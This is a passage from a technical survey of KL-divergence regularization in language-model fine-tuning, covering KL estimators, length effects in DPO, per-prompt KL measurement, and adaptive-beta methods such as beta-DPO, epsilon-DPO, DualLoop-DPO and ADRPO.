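| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 | 1 |

k1 gives the same number for every token, whatever the reference model's probability. Because probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise. In a test by Liu and colleagues, training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Shah and colleagues found that it made several runs unstable. The same k1 works correctly in the reward, where the software treats it as a fixed number and multiplies it by the gradient of the log probability.

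k3 is accurate near the reference model and increasingly wrong away from it, with less than a quarter of the correct force at a ratio of 100 and more than 20 times the correct force at 0.01. The asymmetry that Zhou and colleagues describe is therefore a property of the estimator, not of the KL penalty that GRPO is meant to apply.

Averaged over sampled tokens, the k3 gradient is the exact gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, `KL(π_ref ‖ π)`. This forward KL becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to tokens that the reference model often produces. Suppose the three responses in the earlier example are single tokens, where the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C earns a reward of 1. At beta = 0.1, the optimal policy keeps about 0.02 percent of its probability on A and B under the usual KL, and about 8 percent under forward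 KL. At beta = 1, forward KL instead allows the larger shift toward C, giving it 45 percent compared with 40 percent under the usual KL. Changing the estimator therefore changes the effect of a given beta, by an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved on the prompt.

The gradient from k3 is also noisy. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, the policy samples that token only once in 1,000 times, but the push is then 99 times beta. The update therefore depends heavily on rare tokens like this one, and a response of 10,000 tokens has many more chances to contain one than a response of 100.

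Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward when rollouts come from the current policy. Their proof treats the whole response as a single action. Applying k2 to each token separately and summing the results gives the correct token-level gradient but still omits the penalty for later divergence. They also compared k2 with k3 by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at beta = 0.5. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference model, and its rewards and response lengths varied less.

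Staying closer to the reference doesn't always improve performance. Zhang and Ba compared both directions of KL using an estimator that computes the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and samples one of the rest. On the search tasks, forward KL averaged 42.3 percent and the usual reverse KL averaged 36.4 percent. Reverse KL caught up only when they added a term that encouraged more varied output. This suggests that the direction of k3's gradient may be less of a problem in practice than its noise.

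### DeepSeek-V3.2's correction

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3.2, it corrected k3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy, π, to its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout, π_old:

`corrected k3 = ( π / π_old ) · ( u − 1 − ln u )`

The ratio compensates for rollouts from a slightly older policy, and it also corrects the gradient when the two policies are identical. The ratio then equals 1, but its gradient is not zero. Differentiating the product of the ratio and k3 gives two multiples of the log probability's gradient, `u − 1 − ln u` from the ratio and `1 − u` from k3. They add up to `−ln u`, the log ratio that the correct gradient requires.

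DeepSeek reports that the original k3 was most harmful on tokens that the policy had made much less likely than the reference model. Its very large weights on these tokens produced noisy updates, which accumulated and made training unstable. With the correction, a token that has become 100 times less likely gets a weight of 4.6 times beta instead of 99 times beta. DeepSeek also varied the strength of the penalty by domain.

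The correction makes the token-level gradient unbiased, but the loss still averages over each response's tokens and penalizes each token only for its own divergence. A corrected GRPO run therefore doesn't optimize the per-prompt KL in the original objective.

### Length in DPO

DPO also sums the token log ratios of a response and multiplies the sum by beta to get the implicit reward. The loss compares this reward for the preferred and rejected responses, which usually have different lengths.

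Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log probability of every token in both by 0.05. The policy has not learned to favor either response's content, but the total log probabilities have risen by 10 and 5 nats. At beta = 0.1, the preferred response's implicit reward is therefore higher by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62 percent chance of winning. If the preferred response were the shorter one, its chance would be 38 percent. If every token's log probability fell by 0.05 instead, the longer response would get the lower implicit reward.

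The training signal also depends on response length. For a given pair, the gradient with respect to each token's log probability has the same size, so the total across tokens is larger for a longer response. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a policy can reduce its loss by learning features common to long text, regardless of the content's quality.

SamPO, a variant of DPO, corrects the mismatch by down-sampling. It sums the log ratios over every token in the shorter response and over the same number of tokens drawn at random from the longer one, then compares the two sums. In the example, it uses 100 of the 200 tokens in the preferred response, so both sums are 5 nats and the spurious gap disappears. Unlike averaging, down-sampling keeps the log ratios on the scale of a whole response, so a given beta has a similar effect as in ordinary DPO.

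Down-sampling adds noise. If the token log ratios in the longer response have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum over a random half of its 200 tokens has a standard deviation of about 3.5 nats. At beta = 0.1, this noise changes the gap in implicit reward by about 0.35, not much less than the length error that down-sampling removes. The noise averages out over many updates, but without down-sampling the length error recurs every time the same pair appears.

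SamPO's down-sampling equalizes the number of tokens counted within a pair, but not across prompts. For a 90 percent preference at beta = 0.1, the summed log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 22 nats. If each response contributes half of that difference, the average change is 0.11 nats per token for 100-token responses and 0.011 for 1,000-token responses. The same preference therefore changes token log-probabilities much more on prompts with short responses, with or without SamPO.

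Averaging the log probability over tokens removes this difference, because the required change per token is then the same at any length. Chegini and colleagues describe SimPO, a 2024 method that takes this approach and outperformed DPO on several benchmarks. But SimPO also drops the reference model, so its results don't show how length normalization alone would affect a policy's deviation from a reference.

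## Measurements of KL divergence across prompts

The closed-form optimum implies that KL should vary between prompts with reward scale and difficulty, and the chain rule implies that it should also vary with response length. Checking this requires KL measurements for individual prompts, but most published figures are averages across prompts.

Training runs with similar average KL can end very differently. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models of three sizes to summarize forum posts, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. At similar average KL, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not immediately collapse. They conclude that the amount of KL a model tolerates depends on the model. The same pattern could also come from KL concentrated on a few prompts, or from chance,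 since each setting had one seed.

### Sampling one prompt at a time

We can measure KL on one prompt by sampling M responses from the policy and averaging their log ratios of policy to reference probability. Over several hundred prompts, it is useful to report the median and the upper percentiles as well as the mean. In the earlier example, where nine prompts in ten had a KL of 1 nat and the tenth had 51, the mean is 6, the median is 1 and the 95th percentile is 51.

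This plain average is correct in expectation, and its variance is the variance of a single log ratio divided by M. With few samples, the average can be far from the true KL, or even negative. In the first three-response example, where the KL is 0.84 nats, a single sample gives 1.39 with probability 0.8 and −1.61 or −1.10 otherwise. The standard deviation of this single-sample estimate is 1.10 nats, which is larger than the KL.

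Small samples also miss rare responses. In an earlier example, a policy moved 1 percent of its probability to one-in-a-million responses, for a KL of 0.08 nats. Sixteen rollouts contain none of these responses 85 percent of the time, which gives an estimate of −0.01. If one rollout contains such a response, the estimate rises to about 0.57.

### The Rao-Blackwellized estimator

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise with Rao-Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of a random draw with its exact average. The estimator starts from the same M sampled responses. At each position in a response, it takes the tokens so far as given and computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, summing over the whole vocabulary. It then adds these values along the response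 and averages over the M responses:

`KL_RB = (1/M) · Σ_m Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) )`

where y is the m-th response. By the chain rule, the expected value is the per-prompt KL. The estimate can't be negative, because no term in the sum is, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of plain sampling. The extra computation is modest because both models already produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

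If the three responses are single tokens, the estimator gives exactly 0.84 every time. It also detects the rare responses in the other example if they branch off at a single token, because the exact sum includes that token even if no rollout contains it.

The estimate still varies with the path a response takes. In the earlier theorem example, the policy diverges on only one of two equally likely proof methods, so each rollout gives an estimate of either 10 nats or 0, and only an average over many rollouts approaches the true value of 5.

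Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a small GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts, each the first few words of a review, and sampled 4,000 responses to each. The average KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, estimates of this average had a standard deviation of 0.16 under plain sampling and 0.11 under the new estimator. With ten responses per prompt, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.03. Plain sampling therefore needs about twice as many responses for the same precision.

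These small errors apply to the average over all the prompts. If errors on different prompts are independent, the error on a typical single prompt is about 23 (√512) times as large. That is about 3.6 nats for one plain sample and 2.5 nats for one Rao-Blackwellized sample, compared with an average KL of 6.76 nats. One rollout per prompt can therefore give a precise average but almost no information about any particular prompt.

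The noise in KL estimates also differs between prompts. Amini and colleagues compared the estimators' standard deviations on each prompt and found that the Rao-Blackwellized estimator was consistently the most stable. The k3 formula, applied to whole responses, was extremely noisy on some prompts, especially neutral ones and ones that set up a negative review. The policy occasionally responded to these prompts with a negative review that had a much higher probability under the reference model than under the policy, and k3 grows in proportion to the ratio of those probabilities. Numerical problems also pulled k3's overall average down to 6.28. A researcher who measured KL this way could mistake noise in the estimate for an unusually large shift in the policy on a particular prompt.

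Less noisy KL estimates may also improve training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator's gradient, using values of beta from 0.01 to 0.1. The Rao-Blackwellized runs produced 76 percent of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL.

### Noise and real differences between prompts

Estimates for different prompts vary even when the true KL is the same on all of them. With M independent rollouts per prompt,

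`variance of estimates = variance of true KL + (average variance per rollout) / M`

Suppose every prompt had a true KL of 6.76 nats and the noise were normal, with the standard deviation of 3.6 calculated above. With one rollout per prompt, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates would be about 2.1 and 11.4 nats, which could be mistaken for very uneven regularization. With 16 rollouts per prompt, they would be about 5.6 and 7.9 nats.

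With at least two rollouts per prompt, a researcher can estimate the noise and subtract it. If estimates from 16 rollouts per prompt have a variance of 4 across prompts, and noise contributes about 0.8, then the true KL has a variance of about 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.8 nats. Percentiles need more care, because the prompts with the highest estimates are partly those whose rollouts happened to overestimate the KL. One solution is to select the extreme prompts using half of the rollouts and measure their KL on the other half.

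In a theoretical paper, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) study how to divide a fixed compute budget between prompts and rollouts when estimating the training objective. If every rollout takes the same compute, their error bound is lowest with one rollout per prompt and as many prompts as possible. More rollouts per prompt help only when processing a new prompt takes more compute than generating a response. But a single rollout per prompt is a poor design for comparing prompts, because it gives no way to separate the variance between prompts from the variance among responses to the same prompt.

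### KL on different kinds of prompt

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on 47,000 mathematics problems, one with GRPO and the other with supervised training on a stronger model's solutions. They then measured each version's KL from the base model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, such as using a required format.

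| Training | KL on MATH-500 | KL on IFEval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 0.019 | 4.4 |
| Supervised | 0.372 | 0.283 | 1.3 |

Reinforcement learning moved the model less overall but more unevenly. The values are so small that they are probably per-token averages, in which case the gap in total divergence per prompt also depends on response length. For example, with 1,000 tokens per mathematics solution and 300 per IFEval response, the totals would be 84 and 5.7 nats, a ratio of about 15.

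Huan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero, so no penalty caused or limited this difference. The training set contained only mathematics, so the model's shift on IFEval prompts must have come through parameters that the two tasks share. Uneven KL alone therefore isn't evidence that a penalty is acting unevenly.

A more recent comparison, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does include a penalty. It trained reasoning models to recognize and refuse harmful requests while keeping their general abilities. Each run mixed harmful requests with mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, and used GRPO with four rollouts per prompt. The penalty's coefficient, beta, was 0.001 for the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 0.01 for the one with 671 billion.

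Sun and colleagues then computed the KL from the base model at each token position, averaged over all responses long enough to reach that position. On a safety dataset, KL was high throughout the response, unlike in safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens. On a general dataset, it remained very low. They plot both results but give no numerical values in the text, and they don't name the datasets or the size of the model.

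The contrast is consistent with how much training had to change the model's behavior. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses rose from 53.2 to 98.4 percent, which requires an average KL of at least about 0.55 nats. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose only from 92.8 to 93.1 percent, which requires almost no KL.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate beta, because safety prompts and general prompts differed in other ways:

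- Before reinforcement learning, the models went through supervised training on 100 harmful prompts. This alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 31 to 73, so part of its KL on safety prompts probably arose before any penalty applied.
- Safety responses earned the sum of four scores from a language model that acted as grader, while reasoning responses earned a single score. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale but not the difference in what the rewards measure.
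- Whenever the safety gradient conflicted with the reasoning gradient, the method removed the conflicting part. This directly protects behavior on reasoning prompts, whatever the value of beta.

Averaging by position also hides differences between prompts. Only long responses reach the later positions, so the end of a curve that stays high may describe a minority of the prompts.

### Where reinforcement learning changes a response

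Token-level studies show that KL is uneven within responses too. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using 32 responses to each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. One version was trained with DAPO without a KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. The next-token distributions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83 percent of positions under DAPO and more than 98 percent under SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, but individual responses varied widely.

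The few changed tokens accounted for most of the improvement. Meng and colleagues generated responses with the base model and substituted a token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two diverged strongly. An average of 38 effective substitutions per response, under 4 percent of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8 percent to over 25 percent, about the level of the trained model. Substituting 29 base model tokens into the trained model's responses was enough to erase its gains. DAPO improved accuracy more, and recovering its gains took about 280 tokens.

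Two responses to the same prompt can have different log ratios, depending on which decisions each one reaches. Meng and colleagues plot percentile bands that pool responses to the same problem with responses to different problems, so the bands can't show how much KL differs between problems. A long response can also have a large total divergence even if the divergence is near zero at most positions.

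Their measure also compresses the largest changes. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. If the policy always picks a token to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a thousand, the KL is 6.9 nats and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.689. At one in a million, the KL doubles to 13.8 nats, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises only to 0.693. This keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating an average and works well for finding where a model changed, but it doesn't show well how far the model moved there.

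### How clipping hides large deviations

Some trainers clip log ratios to stabilize training, replacing values above a threshold τ with τ and values below −τ with −τ. Tang, Chen and He prove that the resulting error in the objective is at most beta times the average amount clipped off. More prompts or rollouts don't reduce this error, because clipping changes the quantity being estimated.

Clipping the log ratios almost always lowers the measured KL. Under the policy's own samples, the probability of a log ratio below −τ is at most `exp(−τ)`, or about 1 in 22,000 for τ = 10, so clipping rarely changes negative values. Large positive log ratios have no such limit, and they are most common on the prompts where the policy has moved furthest from the reference model.

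In the earlier example, nine prompts have a KL of 1 nat and a tenth has a KL of 51. If each rollout's log ratio is close to its prompt's KL, clipping the log ratios at τ = 10 lowers the measured KL on the tenth prompt to 10 nats and the average from 6 to 1.9. Clipping also affects training if the trainer subtracts the clipped log ratio from the reward. At beta = 0.1, the penalty on a response cannot exceed 1, so it does not increase as the policy moves from 10 nats to 51.

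Tang, Chen and He propose choosing τ to balance this error against sampling noise, so that a fixed share of the log ratios, those with the largest magnitudes, is clipped. For 512 prompts, 16 rollouts each and 95 percent confidence, their formula clips about 16 percent. In the example, the tenth prompt produces 10 percent of the rollouts, so all of them are clipped. The threshold then lies among the values of the ordinary prompts, and the tenth prompt looks hardly different from them. The rule may be reasonable for estimating an average objective, but it removes the information needed to find outlying prompts. A trainer who clips can keep that information by recording the unclipped log ratios and the share of rollouts clipped on each prompt.

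### Measured and predicted differences

The direct evidence is thinner than the theory. The table lists the main claims and the measurements that bear on them.

| Claim | Direct measurement of KL | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| KL differs between kinds of prompt in one trained model | Yes, by Huan and colleagues without a penalty and by Sun and colleagues with one | Closed-form optimum |
| Harder prompts have more KL at low beta | Three problems, each trained on separately | Closed-form optimum for rewards of 0 or 1 |
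| Prompts with a larger reward scale have more KL | None found | Closed-form optimum, and runs that compare whole reward models |
| Longer responses have more KL at the same difficulty | None found | Chain rule, if training changes habits throughout a response |
| A fixed beta produces the differences | None found | Closed-form optimum |

Measurements show that deviation is uneven across prompts, but the explanation based on beta is still theoretical. Training speed, shared parameters and the choice of training data could all produce similar patterns.

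### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would train one model on a wide mix of prompts at a fixed beta, then measure how each prompt's KL varies with its reward scale, success rate and response length. To optimize the objective that the theory describes, the run should include the KL penalty in the reward, summed over tokens and unclipped, and center the rewards without dividing them by their standard deviation.

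Before training, the researchers would sample several hundred responses to each prompt from the reference model and measure the reward scale s, the success rate p and the average length L. Measuring these on the trained policy would confuse causes with effects, because training changes all three. After training, they would estimate each prompt's KL with the Rao-Blackwellized estimator and fit

`KL(x) = a + b · ln s(x) + c · ln( 1/p(x) ) + d · ln L(x) + error`

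Noise in the KL estimates only adds scatter to this regression, but noise in s and p distorts the coefficients, usually making them too small. Most of the samples should therefore come from the reference model.

With rewards of 0 or 1, the success rate fully determines the reward scale, so a regression can't separate their effects. The researchers could separate them by doubling the reward on a random half of the prompts. The theory predicts that at beta = 0.5, doubling the reward on a prompt with a 1 percent success rate should raise its KL from 0.08 to 0.99 nats. At beta = 0.001, doubling should make almost no difference, because the optimal policy already succeeds nearly every time. Length should have no effect at the optimum once reward scale and success rate are held fixed, so a clearly positive d would suggest that training had changed the model's habits throughout its responses.

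The test also requires repeating the same run at several values of beta, including zero, and with several seeds. Measurements at checkpoints would show whether KL had leveled off, and measurements on held-out prompts would show how much KL spreads through shared parameters. If the coefficients were about the same with and without a penalty, beta would not be causing the uneven deviation. If they moved toward the predicted values as beta rose, and KL had leveled off, the penalty would be distributing KL across prompts as the closed-form optimum predicts.

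## Setting the coefficient for each domain, prompt or response

If a single KL coefficient holds the policy closer to the reference model on some prompts than on others, an obvious remedy is to use several coefficients. Researchers have varied the coefficient by domain, preference pair and individual response. Most wanted to raise benchmark scores rather than make the KL more even across prompts, and they disagree about which prompts should have the higher coefficient.

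### A coefficient for each domain

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) states that domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. The model's last stage of training mixed reasoning, agent and alignment tasks. Fixed rules scored the outcomes of reasoning and agent tasks, while a language model graded general tasks against a rubric for each prompt. A weaker penalty on mathematics makes sense, because fixed rules are harder to exploit than a language model grader. But the paper gives neither the coefficients nor a comparison with a single beta, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

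Domain coefficients can correct for differences in reward scale between domains. If rewards are normally distributed, a domain whose rewards have four times the standard deviation needs four times the beta to reach the same KL. Domain coefficients can't correct for differences within a domain, such as the higher KL that a low beta produces on mathematics problems the reference model rarely solves.

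### Training without a KL penalty

Some recent recipes set beta to zero. *AGPO* (2026), which introduces a method that learns mainly from incorrect rollouts, compares betas of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Single-attempt accuracy was highest at zero on all five test sets, 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points higher than at 0.001. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts differed by less than a point. However, performance at zero declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

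Sometimes memory limits determine the choice, rather than performance. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on training a model for science and mathematics, drops the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not fit together in the memory of two H100 processors.

A beta of zero is also qualitatively different from a very small one. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time, with a thousand equally likely correct responses. With a tiny positive beta, the optimal policy keeps all thousand at equal probability, for a KL of 0.69 nats. With beta at zero, a policy that always gives the same correct response scores equally well on the objective, despite a KL of 7.6 nats, so the outcome depends on the path of training.

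Other parts of the recipe then have to limit drift. A prompt stops changing the policy once all its rollouts succeed. A low learning rate and early stopping limit how far the policy moves in total. *Aryabhata 2* uses clipping with a looser limit on increases in probability than on decreases. Clipping limits the change in each round but not the total. If a token starts out rare enough and its probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each round, it is more than 6,000 times as likely after 48 rounds.

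For each rollout with a negative advantage, DeepSeek also computes the log ratio of each token's probability under the policy that generated the rollout to its probability under the current policy. If the average over tokens exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek excludes the rollout from the reward part of the loss. This limits the damage from stale rollouts, but like clipping, it measures distance from a recent policy, not from the reference model.

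In controlled experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward was sparse and arrived only at the end, with error rising during training. A KL penalty with beta = 0.04 prevented the collapse. It measured distance from the policy that generated the rollouts, because the models were trained from scratch and had no reference model. The result therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves in each round of training, but it has little bearing on whether a fixed reference is necessary.

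### How beta changes a DPO update

In reinforcement learning, raising beta strengthens the penalty and leaves the reward as it was. In DPO, beta multiplies the log ratios inside the loss, so raising it has two effects that can work against each other. Suppose a share p of labels favors one response in a pair, and h is the shift in that response's log odds relative to the reference model. The loss pushes h upward with a force of

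`beta · [ p − σ( beta · h ) ]`

At the start, h is zero and σ is one half, so the force is proportional to beta. The force reaches zero when h is `ln[ p/(1 − p) ] / beta`, which is inversely proportional to beta. The table shows both effects for a 90 percent preference.

| | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Force at the start | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Force after a shift of 3 nats | 0.033 | 0.041 |
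| Force after a shift of 4 nats | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Shift at which the force reaches zero | 22 nats | 4.4 nats |

The policy starts moving five times as fast at beta = 0.5 as at beta = 0.1, but at 0.5 it stops after 4.4 nats, whereas at 0.1 it has much further to go. The force on the policy is the same at both settings when the shift is about 3.3 nats. A short run may end before that point, and then the higher beta moves the policy further from the reference model, the opposite of what the optimum implies.

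If every label favors the same response, the force never reaches zero and only its size matters. Raising beta slightly strengthens the force when beta · h is below about 1.28 and weakens it when beta · h is above that value. At 1.28, the policy implies a 78 percent chance that the preferred response wins.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam cancel much of the effect of changing beta equally for all pairs, but not the effect of differences in beta between pairs in the same batch.

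### Batch margins in beta-DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *β-DPO* that the best beta depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ in quality. They trained small Pythia models on two versions of a set of human-labeled dialogues. In the first, the two responses were similar in quality. In the second, a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model had written the rejected responses, which widened the gap. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42 to 33 percent on the close pairs, while a higher beta tended to help on the pairs with a large gap. They argue that close pairs are informative and justify large updates, whereas a low beta overfits to pairs that are easy to tell apart.

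Their rule starts from a base value, beta_0, and adjusts it for pair i:

`beta_i = beta_0 · [ 1 + α · ( M_i − M_0 ) ]`

`M_i` is the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses under the current policy, `M_0` is a running average of that gap, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly beta is adjusted. A pair with a gap above `M_0` gets a higher beta.

Applying the rule to each pair separately made training unstable, possibly because the formula can produce negative coefficients. At α = 0.5, a pair whose gap is 3 below average gets a coefficient of −0.5 · beta_0, and a negative coefficient makes the DPO loss favor the rejected response. Wu and colleagues therefore use the average gap of a whole batch in place of `M_i`, and they filter out pairs with extreme gaps. They report improvements of more than 10 percent over DPO on models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

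Averaging gaps over a batch removes most of the variation that motivated the method. If gaps have a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, their averages over independent batches of 64 have a standard deviation of 0.25. At α = 0.5, beta then typically changes by about 12 percent. All pairs in a batch share the same beta, so the method can't treat two prompts in the batch differently.

### Perturbing beta in epsilon-DPO

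*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets beta separately for each preference pair. Its method, epsilon-DPO, estimates the policy that training would have produced with a slightly lower beta, beta/(1 + ε), and with a slightly higher one, beta/(1 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. It then computes the log-likelihood ratio of the preferred to the rejected response at all three values of beta. If the ratio falls steadily as beta rises, a lower beta separates the two responses better, so the pair gets the lower value. If the ratio rises steadily, the pair gets the higher value. Otherwise beta stays the same.

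Training a separate model for each alternative beta would take far too much compute, so Lee and colleagues approximate these models by combining the logits of the policy and the reference model at each token. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. For the lower beta, the combination is (1 + ε) times the policy's logits minus ε times the reference model's. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the test adds almost no computation.

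At the closed-form optimum, dividing beta by 1 + ε multiplies the shift h by 1 + ε. For whole responses, the log-likelihood ratio therefore rises at the lower beta exactly when h is positive, that is, when the policy favors the preferred response more than the reference model does. So the rule lowers beta on pairs that the policy has begun to learn and raises it on pairs where the policy has moved the wrong way. The method itself normalizes probabilities at every token, which can change the test's result for some pairs.

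Lee and colleagues found that their rule adjusts beta in the opposite direction from beta-DPO, raising it on pairs with smaller gaps in implicit reward. They see this as an advantage, because a higher beta gives confusing pairs more weight in the gradient. They also show examples in which the size of the gap does not reflect the quality of the pair. Wu and colleagues treat a higher beta as caution, while Lee and colleagues treat it as a stronger push. The force calculation supports Lee and colleagues' view for pairs that the policy is still unsure about.

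Each group compares its method, beta-DPO or epsilon-DPO, with ordinary DPO. Lee and colleagues also compare theirs with TR-DPO, which keeps beta fixed and changes the reference model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of TR-DPO. A soft update blends some of the policy's weights into the reference model at every step, while a hard update copies all the weights at fixed intervals. A hard update resets h to zero on every pair, so the push returns to its starting strength and the policy can move further from the original model. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model as judge, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long responses.

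| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| beta-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | not reported |
| TR-DPO, hard update | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, soft update | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| epsilon-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

Epsilon-DPO leads on two of the three measures and trails TR-DPO on raw win rate. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Epsilon-DPO scored 17.2 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with 16.3 percent for DPO and 21.0 percent for SimPO, which has no reference model.

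Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the Anthropic HH dialogues at four starting values of beta from 0.01 to 0.5. Epsilon-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. TR-DPO moved further from the original model than either, and didn't perform as well as epsilon-DPO at the same KL. These results are averages over prompts, so they show that epsilon-DPO has a better tradeoff between KL and performance, but not how the KL was distributed across prompts.

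The method may also adapt less to each pair than it appears to. After every step, the batch's average beta becomes the starting value for the next batch. At ε = 0.01, the betas within a batch never differ by more than about 2 percent, but the starting value can change much more over many steps. If the method lowers beta for 60 percent of pairs and raises it for 40 percent at every step, the starting value falls by 61 percent over 500 steps. Much of the gain could therefore come from a well-chosen schedule for a single beta. A run that gave every pair the batch average would test this.

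### Two feedback loops in DualLoop-DPO

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines a response to uncertainty with a KL target. The fast loop of the method, DualLoop-DPO, multiplies a base coefficient by 1 + 4H, where H is the entropy of the current batch, so an entropy of 0.5 triples beta. The slow loop adjusts the base using a moving average of KL:

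`beta_base ← beta_base · exp[ 0.01 · ( KL_avg − KL_target ) / KL_target ]`

The target is 0.04, and the base can't leave the range from 0.05 to 2.

The two loops are based on different assumptions about what beta does. Chai raises beta on uncertain batches because a higher beta strengthens the gradient, and warns that a high beta causes drift from the reference model. But the slow loop raises beta when KL is too high. Early in training, when h is small, this strengthens the gradient that caused the drift. If KL stayed at twice its target for all 120 steps, the base beta would more than triple. The slow loop works as intended only on pairs where h is large enough that a higher beta weakens the gradient.

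Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 300 preference pairs, with one random seed. On 200 new prompts from the same dataset, two language model judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the untrained model 87 percent of the time and to DPO with a fixed beta 86 percent of the time. The win rate against fixed-beta DPO fell to 78 percent without the moving average and to 80 percent without the fast loop.

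The size of DualLoop-DPO's advantage over other adaptive methods depends on the judge. It won about 91 percent of comparisons with beta-DPO and epsilon-DPO when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and about 64 percent when Gemini 2.0 Flash was. Across all comparisons, the judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chai attributes the low agreement to differences in style between responses of nearly equal quality.

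The fixed-beta baseline was also weak. Chai tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.2 did best, so a higher value might have done better. In a run this short, the adaptive method may have outperformed the baseline partly because the fast loop raised beta, which made the updates larger.

The most troubling result is on Anthropic HH, where judges choosing the safer response to 200 prompts preferred DualLoop-DPO to the untrained model only 30.5 percent of the time. All the DPO variants did worse than the untrained model, but DualLoop-DPO lost the least, and it won 83 percent of comparisons with the fixed-beta version. Training on general preferences had made responses less safe, and a controller that tracked average KL did not prevent this. Chai does not report the KL on these prompts, so it isn't clear whether the policy moved far on them or moved a little in a harmful direction.

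### Advantage-based coefficients in ADRPO

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, go down to single responses. Their method, ADRPO, gives each rollout its own coefficient,

`beta_0 − A`

where A is the rollout's advantage. Good rollouts get a weaker penalty, so that the policy can exploit them, and poor ones get a stronger penalty.

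GRPO's advantages are far larger than the usual beta. When one rollout in four is correct, its advantage is 1.73, and at beta_0 = 0.04 its coefficient would be −1.69. Fan and colleagues therefore clip the advantage to between −0.04 and 0.04, which keeps the coefficient between 0 and 0.08. In a group of eight rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1, every nonzero advantage is at least 0.38 in magnitude, so all of them are clipped. Whatever the size of the advantage, this removes the penalty from correct rollouts and doubles it on incorrect ones.

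This also changes the average coefficient on each prompt. With one correct rollout out of eight, it is 0.07, and with seven correct it is 0.01. If all eight succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the coefficient is 0.04. ADRPO therefore regularizes a prompt more strongly when the policy usually fails on it.

The stronger penalty on incorrect rollouts doesn't always discourage them. A KL penalty pulls a response's probability toward its value under the reference model, whether the current probability is higher or lower. If training has already made a wrong answer less likely than it is under the reference model, the doubled penalty pushes its probability back up.

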